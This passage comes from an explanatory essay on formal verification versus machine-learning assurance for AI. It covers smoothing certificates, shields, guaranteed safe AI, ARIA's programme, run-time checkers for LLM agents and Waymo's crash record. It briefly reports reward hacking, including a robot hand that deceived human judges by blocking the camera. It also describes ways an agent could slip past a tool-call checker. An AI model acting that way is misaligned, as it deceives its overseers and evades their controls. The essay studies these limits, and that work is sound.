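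Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.32 leaves at least 74 percent. A shift of 0.64 may leave only 50 percent, at which point the runner-up can catch up. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone can never justify a larger radius.

The argument applies to networks of any size or design, but the network must classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, one smoothed network had an ordinary accuracy of 57 percent and a certified accuracy of 37 percent at a radius of 1. For the two-billion-parameter network of Hu and colleagues, the figures are 41.0 and 22.4 percent, so the older statistical method still performs clearly better at this radius.

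### A proof that starts from an estimate

The theorem is a proof, but nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a real network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 more, and calculate a lower limit for *p*_A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
3. Use 1 minus that limit for *p*_B, and put both into the formula. If the limit is not above one half, give no certificate.

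If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. If only 100 copies were used and 90 agreed, the radius would be just under 0.4.

For each image, there is at most a 0.1 percent chance that unlucky noise led to a radius that is too large, so someone who certifies 10,000 images should expect that up to ten of the certificates might be wrong. If the estimate of *p*_A is sound, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change within the radius. The guarantee therefore also holds against attackers, unlike a conformal guarantee about randomly altered images.

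In practice, the program also only approximates the smoothed classifier, since it samples noise for every prediction. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds on 2019 hardware, too slow for a drone that makes ten decisions a second. The program also gave no answer for 12 percent of the images because the vote was too close. A certificate took 110 seconds. Researchers still use the procedure, sometimes with fewer copies. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, uses 10,000 per CIFAR-10 image.

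### Limiting the average cost

For policies, machine learning researchers developed constrained reinforcement learning. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward and must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit.

The most common method multiplies the cost by a weight λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts λ during training. In the earlier example, the drone chooses between a short route, which earns 0.98 points on average before any penalty but ends in a crash on 2 percent of flights, and a long, safe route, which earns 0.7 points. Each crash now has a cost of 1, and the limit is one crash in 100 flights. When λ is 10, the short route still scores higher, so the drone takes it and exceeds the limit. The program then raises λ. Above 14, the long route scores higher, the crashes stop, and λ falls again. The best permitted policy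 takes each route half the time, which earns 0.84 points on average and leads to a crash on 1 percent of flights. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but has to accept crashes while the program searches for it.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may break the limit if the penalty weight starts too low, and learn slowly if it starts too high. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead restricts each update so that the expected cost rises by no more than a small tolerance, but this takes more computation. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites later refinements, including a way to reduce swings in the penalty weight.

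A limit on the average cost per episode permits very uneven behaviour. A policy that has no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the hundredth meets an average limit of 1, and so does a policy with a cost of 1 every time. An absolute shield would block the harmful action in the hundredth episode, provided its model predicted the harm. But if the cost of 100 stands for a crash, a probabilistic shield that allows a 1 percent risk could permit the same policy.

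The two approaches therefore differ most in when the limit applies and what it depends on. A shield can enforce its limit from the first training flight, but it needs a model. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) points out that methods that penalize unsafe behavior need neither a model of the machine's motion nor a separate description of the safe states. But *ProSh* stresses that these methods give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the finished policy.

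### Shields and cost limits in the same experiments

Several papers compare the approaches directly. In one, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield against CPO and against PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method with an adjustable penalty. They raised the permitted risk to 50 percent because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian struggled with small limits. Even then, neither method settled on a policy within a million steps in four of the six environments. In the other two, CPO found the best policy roughly within the limit, but much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed in both.

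*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a hard override, which replaces a command if a one-step prediction shows a violation, with an adjustable penalty based on the same prediction. The override allowed no violations. With the penalty, a simulated quadrotor had violations in up to 35 percent of steps even with the best version saved during training, and 59 percent with the final version. On a pendulum, the final version had violations in an average of 43 percent of steps, with a standard deviation of 49, so results varied widely between training runs.

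*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares a shielded agent with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which use cost limits. These two methods often earned more reward than the shielded agent but continued to cause some violations. The shield relied on a model learned during training, so it also allowed violations early on. After that it prevented all of them, although the underlying policy remained unsafe.

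These results favour shields where violations are unacceptable and a good model exists. However, researchers proposing a shield or an override ran all three comparisons, and constrained methods are sensitive to their settings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) chose these settings more fairly, by trying a range of cost limits and penalty adjustments and keeping the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task.

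### What each side borrowed

Researchers in certified training took interval arithmetic from program analysis and used it inside the training loop. They also rely on verifiers to measure their results, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did with α,β-CROWN. Formal methods groups, in turn, adopted robust training. Kaulen and colleagues note in their report on VNN-COMP 2025 that CORA, which began as a verification tool, can now train robust networks by passing batches of zonotopes through them on a graphics processor. Some methods combine the two traditions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* uses an adjustable penalty during training and a shield that corrects commands afterwards.

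Cohen and colleagues objected in 2019 that exact verifiers had not scaled beyond about 100,000 units, and handled that many only when training had limited what the network could learn. That objection is weaker now that α,β-CROWN has proved properties of the much larger VGGNet16. Brau and colleagues add that complete verification is too slow to run while a system is operating, which is still true for large networks.

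### Is a small change the right thing to prove anything about?

Certified training, Lipschitz networks and smoothing mostly prove local robustness, which may be the wrong goal. Local robustness doesn't require the right answer. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it will also be wrong about every similar image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires labelled images, and the images a drone sees in flight have no labels.

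The distance between two images is also a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. In a greyscale picture 32 pixels high that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel sideways changes 32 values by their full range, a distance of about 5.7. A person would hardly notice the change, but the distance is nearly nine times the radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example.

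A change within the certified radius can still change the correct answer. A distant aircraft might darken four pixels of a drone's camera image by 80 levels each, a distance of 0.63. If the network answers "clear sky" for the empty image with a certified radius of 0.64, the certificate guarantees that it will wrongly give the same answer when the aircraft appears.

Robustness is more useful for controllers with a few measured inputs than for networks that take images. If a distance sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres, a proof that covers every reading within 0.1 metres of the true distance covers every error the sensor can make. An engineer can find that margin in the sensor's data sheet, but has no similar source for how much an image can change before its meaning changes.

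## Do these methods reach language models and general AI systems?

In June 2016, at about the time Seshia and colleagues published their programme for verified AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a different agenda for preventing accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the trained system does something harmful instead. The paper illustrates five research problems with a robot that cleans an office.

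| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest work in formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraints |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | Specifications kept separate from the reward |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because asking about every object takes too long | Little, since someone must first write the rule down |
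| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Shields |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory as if it were an office | Monitors that check a model's assumptions |

The first three problems arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective, or because consulting the right one takes too many resources. Formal methods researchers have worked mostly on the last two, which remain even when the objective is right. A verifier starts from a specification, whereas much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is about how to obtain a good one.

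The vase shows how difficult that can be. Weld and Etzioni would have listed it among the things the robot must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such thing, so they consider a general penalty on change, such as the distance between the office's current state and its starting state. But a robot that minimised this distance would also stop people from moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. A verifier could prove that a robot obeys any of these formulas, but a correct proof that it minimises the distance from the starting state would not prevent it from interfering with the chairs.

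*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini that divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Most verification research takes the specification as given and works on robustness.

### Size is only part of the difficulty

The networks in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe had at most 138 million parameters. The vision transformers among them, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 each. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, about 2.5 million times as many as one of those vision transformers.

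A much faster verifier would still need a property to prove. For images, that is usually local robustness. In text, a small change can reverse the meaning, as when someone adds "don't" to "delete the backups". Most requests also have many acceptable answers, so there is no single label to preserve.

Language models also work in a closed loop. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. An agent built on a language model can also call tools, which are programs for tasks such as searching the web, editing files or sending email. Its plant therefore includes people and their computers, and nobody has an equation of motion for them.

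### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that formal verification can nevertheless provide a framework for AI safety in general. The 17 co-authors include Seshia; Clark Barrett, who co-created Reluplex; Christian Szegedy, who reported adversarial examples in 2013; and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. They grade the options for each component by how much safety the options would provide if they worked, regardless of how hard they are to achieve.

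| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
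| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
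| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Many of the closed-loop proofs for cars and drones reach level 9, but they use hand-written models and level 3 specifications. Chatbot developers mostly rely on tests, with people or other AI systems judging what counts as harmful.

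Moving a chatbot up the scale is hard. Whether advice does harm depends on what the reader does with it, so proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a detailed model of the world. The designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A measurable stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss all three difficulties, but argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective of some kind.

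They also propose including people in the world model without predicting what they will do. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Shields handle wind the same way, by assuming the worst case. This works for a pedestrian, whose walking speed is limited, but someone reading a chatbot's advice can do almost anything with it, so guarding against the worst case may rule out every useful answer.

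### How far a world model can be trusted

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a guarantee can take account of doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the system satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

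The delivery drone makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a 99.9 percent guarantee over one hour requires an ε of no more than about one in 36 million. To support that bound with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of flight in which the model was never wrong. But 3,000 hours without a crash would support the same claim about crashes without any proof. The proof does have some advantages. Engineers can reuse the flight data for another controller, provided it doesn't take the drone into new conditions, and many model errors are harmless. Still, the final guarantee depends on flight testing, which formal verification was supposed to improve on.

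Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this suggests sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The inference seems too quick, because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route. They reply more convincingly that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine them.

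### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the check into hardware. In their example, terrorists try to use an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make its DNA, and drones to spread it. The design program, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each run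 only with a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to verify language models, because they consider the models' inner workings too messy. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, then deploying those algorithms as ordinary, verified code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which an automated method turned the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers into a Python program. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Addition has an obvious specification and a short program, but nobody knows whether a short program exists for most of what a language model does.

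In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software would not make it fail on Mars, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of it.

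Dickson considers biology much harder still. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state is also a problem, since a map of just one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would have to establish that their machine is the one the proof describes, and a chatbot's user cannot inspect the machine it runs on at all.

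A published reply to Dickson argues that the critique attacks a proposal nobody made. Checking whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body, and Dalrymple and colleagues list this narrower guarantee. For example, a synthesiser could refuse any order that shares a long enough stretch with an entry on a list of dangerous sequences. Existing methods can easily verify such a rule because it concerns only strings of letters, but the rule gives no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list. However, Tegmark and Omohundro did write of designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's argument seems right against that claim.

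Some defenders also point out that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for an operating system or a lock, but it doesn't help with a virus or a reader's mind, which nobody designed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction. He welcomes AI that produces verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

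### A programme that changed course

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper". An AI system would propose a plan, such as one for balancing an electricity grid, and the plan would go ahead only with a proof that it met the specification in a world model. The aim was to show that such systems were useful, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

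ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit body to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had exceeded expectations, so general-purpose models would probably soon gain the required skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

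The programme's goal changed as well. In the updated thesis of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The applications part of the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with eight projects sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

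ARIA's programme originally aimed to constrain a powerful AI with proofs. It now mostly studies how to use powerful AI to prove properties of other systems, although one aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents. The programme still includes research on learned controllers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theory projects on certifying AI agents and on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a design, close to the Simplex architecture, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

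### Rules for what an agent may do

Run-time enforcement is easier to apply to language models than proof is, because the enforcer needs to see only the agent's actions. Suppose a company's agent must not email anyone outside the company after opening a confidential file. A checker sits between the agent and its tools and records every call. When the agent tries to send an email outside the company, the checker blocks it if the record shows that the agent has opened a confidential file.

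Unlike the drone's shield, this checker doesn't need a model of the environment, because the violation is itself a tool call that the checker can block just before it runs. The checker cannot enforce a rule such as "the customer database stays accurate" by blocking calls, because other people and programs also change the database. It also cannot ensure that the agent eventually answers every customer, because blocking a call doesn't make the agent do anything.

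*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system of this kind, Agent-C, with a mathematical proof that the record of tool calls always obeys the rules. (LLM stands for large language model.) *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* restricts what the rules may mention. They can refer to the outputs of earlier calls, but not to the output of the current call or a later one. The reason becomes clear from the steps of the proof:

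1. Suppose the record has obeyed the rules so far.
2. The agent proposes a call, which goes ahead only if the record would still obey the rules with the call added.
3. The tool runs, and its output joins the record. No rule about this step depends on that output, so the output cannot turn a permitted call into a violation.
4. The same argument applies to the next call, and so on for a run of any length.

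The restriction excludes some reasonable rules. For example, the rule "never open a file that turns out to contain medical data" depends on the file's contents, which the checker can inspect only after the file is open. A designer could instead require the agent to look up the file's label first, but that works only if the label is correct.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that most existing defences are rule-based. Systems such as AgentSpec, Progent and GuardAgent test conditions on tool calls, and several simpler defences examine only a single call or prompt. Checking calls one at a time can miss harm that arises from a sequence of individually harmless calls. The study instead uses metric first-order temporal logic, which can express time limits and connect the data in different calls. For example, a rule could require every payment above £1,000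 to have been approved within the previous 24 hours. An existing program called MonPoly checks the record of calls against the rule.

The study applied this approach to recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. Its main finding is that success depends as much on what the record contains as on what the logic can express. If the record shows that the agent sent an email but omits the recipient, no formula can determine whether it went to a colleague or a stranger. Formal methods researchers have put far more work into designing logics than into deciding what to record.

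Other designs resemble earlier work on controllers. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites Sponsio, which enforces contracts while an agent runs, and ProbGuard, which uses probabilities to predict trouble, as a probabilistic shield does.

In all these systems, the guarantee covers only the recorded calls and the written rules. The agent in the email example could copy figures from the confidential file into a public calendar, since the rule mentions only email. It could also write a small program that opens the file, and the record might show only that the agent ran a program. The checker also doesn't check whether an email is truthful or whether the task was a good idea. Within those limits, the guarantee holds even if the language model tries to break the rule.

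### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification used to require so much expert labour that few people attempted it for large programs. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 has taken many person-years, and the work continues. For the AArch64 processor family, engineers finished proving in 2024 that the kernel's code is correct, and in 2025 that it protects data from unauthorised changes. Proofcraft (2026) reports a further proof, completed in August 2026, that the kernel also keeps data confidential under a published list of assumptions.

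AI is changing this quickly. In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof language Lean, described Signal Shot, a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the messaging service's protocol and code. In November, Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had proved that Signal's core cryptographic code has the security properties the team had specified. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to take over this kind of work. Dickson had also accepted that AI would help with proving, but had doubts about the modelling and the specification.

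The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, shows the difference between these tasks. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November, having found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No person could have read the proof in that time, but people only had to trust the checker and confirm that the file stated the right theorem. The theorem is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. This statement is short, and mathematicians had agreed on it long before anyone could prove it.

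Once Lean has accepted a proof of a theorem about numbers, nothing remains to be shown, but a theorem about a drone is about equations, and someone still has to show that the drone obeys them. There is no agreed theorem that expresses "this assistant does not harm its users", and even a 17-million-line proof of the wrong theorem would not establish that claim.

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. When Reluplex found 35 violations of one aircraft property, people investigated and discovered that the specification was at fault. Had the proof succeeded, they would have had no such reason to check the specification. An AI that writes both the program and the specification could even produce a useless program that meets its specification. For example, a messaging program that never sends anything keeps every message secret. Ammann accepts that trust will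 increasingly rest on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases in them.

There are also limits to what can be proved. The US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Results in Gödel's tradition usually show that no single method works for every system, which does not rule out proofs about particular systems.

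For neural networks, the length of the proof may be a more practical obstacle. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect that some safe networks have no short proof of safety. A better AI mathematician could not find short proofs for those networks, though it may find them for networks whose structure it can exploit, or write a verifier that checks cases faster, as Vibecheck does. But Signal's engineers can also rewrite a function that is hard to verify, while the developer of a language model that is hard to verify can only train another one and try again.

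## Where do the two cultures disagree about what counts as assurance?

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of formal proof for ordinary programs long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Many of the arguments that now divide formal methods and machine learning researchers first appeared in that dispute.

### The quarrel over program proofs

In the 1970s many researchers hoped that programmers would one day prove their programs correct instead of relying on tests. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against this in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Nobody reads a proof about a program, they argued, because it is long, dull and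 useful only for that program. They also doubted that successes with short textbook algorithms would carry over to systems that issue bills or tickets, whose specifications are long, untidy and always changing.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a theorem can describe an algorithm or an idealised machine, but a running program is a physical process. Only observation can show whether a real chip behaves like the idealised machine, so a proof alone cannot guarantee what a computer will do. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal, *Communications of the ACM*, to condemn the article and the editors' decision to print it.

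In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a lawsuit that nearly required a court to decide what counts as a proof. Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised its design as mathematically proved. Charter Technologies, a company that had invested in the chip, sued the ministry over that description in 1991 but went into liquidation before the court could rule.

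The complaint that nobody reads the proofs is much weaker now that a program can check every step of a proof, however long. Most network verifiers don't yet produce proofs that a small program could check, but that is a limitation of the tools rather than the idea. People still have to read the specification, because no program can compare it with what they meant. The doubt about scaling up from small examples applies to neural networks as much as it did to billing systems, and Fetzer's objection applies to every closed-loop proof about a car or a drone.

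Some of the people involved partly changed their minds. Tony Hoare, who invented one of the standard methods for proving programs correct, asked in the title of a 1996 paper how software had become so reliable without proof. He gave much of the credit to good management, thorough testing and programming habits that limit the damage from mistakes. He still thought research on proof was worthwhile, partly because its concepts had improved how people design programs.

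### All behaviours or typical ones

A proof covers every behaviour that the model allows, however unlikely. Formal methods researchers have good reasons to want this, because an attacker can look for the one input that causes a failure, and identical copies of a controller all have the same weaknesses. Suppose a fault affects one decision in a million. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, it would occur about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, it would occur 360 times a day. Human drivers make mistakes much more often than that, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver and place to place.

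The case for judging typical behaviour is that passengers care about their total risk, and a proof may leave most of that risk unchanged. Suppose one controller has a proof that it never crashes in dry weather, but it crashes on one trip in 10,000 in the rain. Another has no proof and crashes on one trip in 100,000 in any weather. If it rains on a fifth of all trips, the controller with the proof crashes twice as often. Guarantees can also reduce ordinary performance, as when certified training lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images.

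Average scores can also hide how inconsistent a system is. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each try right, independently of the others, it will get five in a row right 86 percent of the time and 100 in a row about 5 percent of the time.

An agent that takes hundreds of steps and can't correct its mistakes needs to be far more reliable than a good single-try score shows it to be. Testers can measure consistency by repeating each question and varying its wording. The result is still an estimate from a sample, not a guarantee, but it brings testing closer to the formal methods researchers' concern with a system's worst behaviour.

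### A stated specification or learned preferences

Machine learning researchers often have a system learn what people want from examples. The standard method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others. People watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the formula

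P(people prefer clip 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. This is a strong argument for learned preferences, because nobody had a formula for a good backflip, and nobody has one for a helpful answer or a considerate driver either. A written specification of any of these would probably be wrong, and proving that a system satisfies a wrong specification provides little assurance.

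Another experiment from the same project supports the opposite view. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that people watching the clips thought it was grasping. The reward model had learned what looks good to a judge, and there was no document to check it against. A written rule can be wrong too, but an engineer, a regulator or a court can read it and object. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield's specification is independent of what the agent is trying to learn, so changing the task doesn't change the safety rule.

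The two cultures disagree less than it may seem. People can state some requirements briefly, such as a minimum distance from the car in front, and for these a learned substitute for the written rule has little advantage. For requirements that people recognise but can't define, formal methods researchers have no better source than human judgement. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept this when they allow learned components inside a logical specification. The hard cases combine both kinds of requirement. "Never enter a closed lane" is a short rule, but a car needs a trained network to recognise that a row of cones means the lane is closed.

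### A proof about a model or a measurement of the real system

Fetzer's critics were angry at the suggestion that they had overlooked the difference between a program and a machine, which limits what a proof can guarantee. Thirty-seven years later, in the same journal, Könighofer and colleagues listed the same kind of limitation among their article's key points. They state that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model".

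Measurements on the real system avoid this problem. A car that has driven through a city for a year has encountered rain, pedestrians and faults in its own sensors, whether or not anyone thought to model them. But a measurement describes one version of the system under past conditions. If the developer retrains the network, the old miles are, strictly speaking, not evidence about the new weights, whereas a verifier can check the new network overnight against the same model. Collecting the data also takes time, and people may get hurt in the meantime.

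Each side needs the other's evidence. Engineers establish that a model is accurate by measuring the machine, and they must assume something about the future to draw conclusions about next year from last year's measurements. Which assumption is easier to defend depends on the system. It is usually the equations of motion for a satellite or a pendulum, but for city traffic it may well be that next month will resemble last month.

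### A small system fully covered or a capable one partly tested

On the formal side, Kaulen and colleagues hold that formal guarantees are essential for certification and reliability in safety-critical applications. On this view, engineers should use a network small enough to verify, or put a small verified component in charge of a large unverified one, as in the Simplex architecture. They can then say exactly what the system will not do without having to trust a test set.

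Machine learning researchers reply that capability also contributes to safety. A car needs a large network to notice a child in dark clothing at night, and no verified program can do this. Replacing the network with a smaller one to get a proof could lead to deaths. Verified networks may also give a misleading impression of progress if verification never extends to the networks people use. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a similar criticism of the verified textbook algorithms of the 1970s.

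Many formal methods researchers hold a mixed view. Könighofer and colleagues write that neural networks perform tasks at a level no other method can match, while symbolic methods offer guarantees but handle simpler problems. They present shielding as a way to get both the performance and the guarantees. NNV's conformal mode for large networks is a similar compromise. How much a small verified component helps depends on where the failures occur. For example, a verified emergency brake helps only if the car sees the obstacle in time.

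### The record of a driverless car

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has more evidence about a learned system in public use than almost anyone. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower than that of human drivers.

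These comparisons need several adjustments. Driverless car companies must report even minor contacts, but people often don't report their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate on the assumption that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The company also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.

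The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, did its own study. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* says that researchers can't compare driverless and human crash rates without a good deal of work on the data. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that they had to discard about a quarter of the driverless crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The IIHS counted crashes that a typical driver would report to the police, with or without injuries, so its 68 percent doesn't contradict Waymo's 82 percent.

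On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to drive around police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had led to restrictions and corrective measures in May. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the state's motor vehicle department on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo responded that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

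None of this conflicts with the crash record. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers covers ordinary streets and excludes freeways. The record also counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone adds only crash-free miles. In formal methods terms, the cars violated the safety property "never enter a closed lane". A few seconds of recording are enough to show the violation, so the regulator didn't need a crash rate to act.

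The regulator seems to have the stronger case for the ban. Three cars made the same mistake at one site after Waymo had tried to correct it. People work on foot behind those cones, and the alternative was to wait until some of them were hurt and counted in the injury figures. California also left the city service running, where the measurements are good. Someone who judges by outcomes could object that nobody was hurt and that the ban may cause harm, because passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway will often ride with a human driver, who may be more dangerous. That would be a good argument if Waymo had a freeway record comparable to its record on city streets, but it doesn't.

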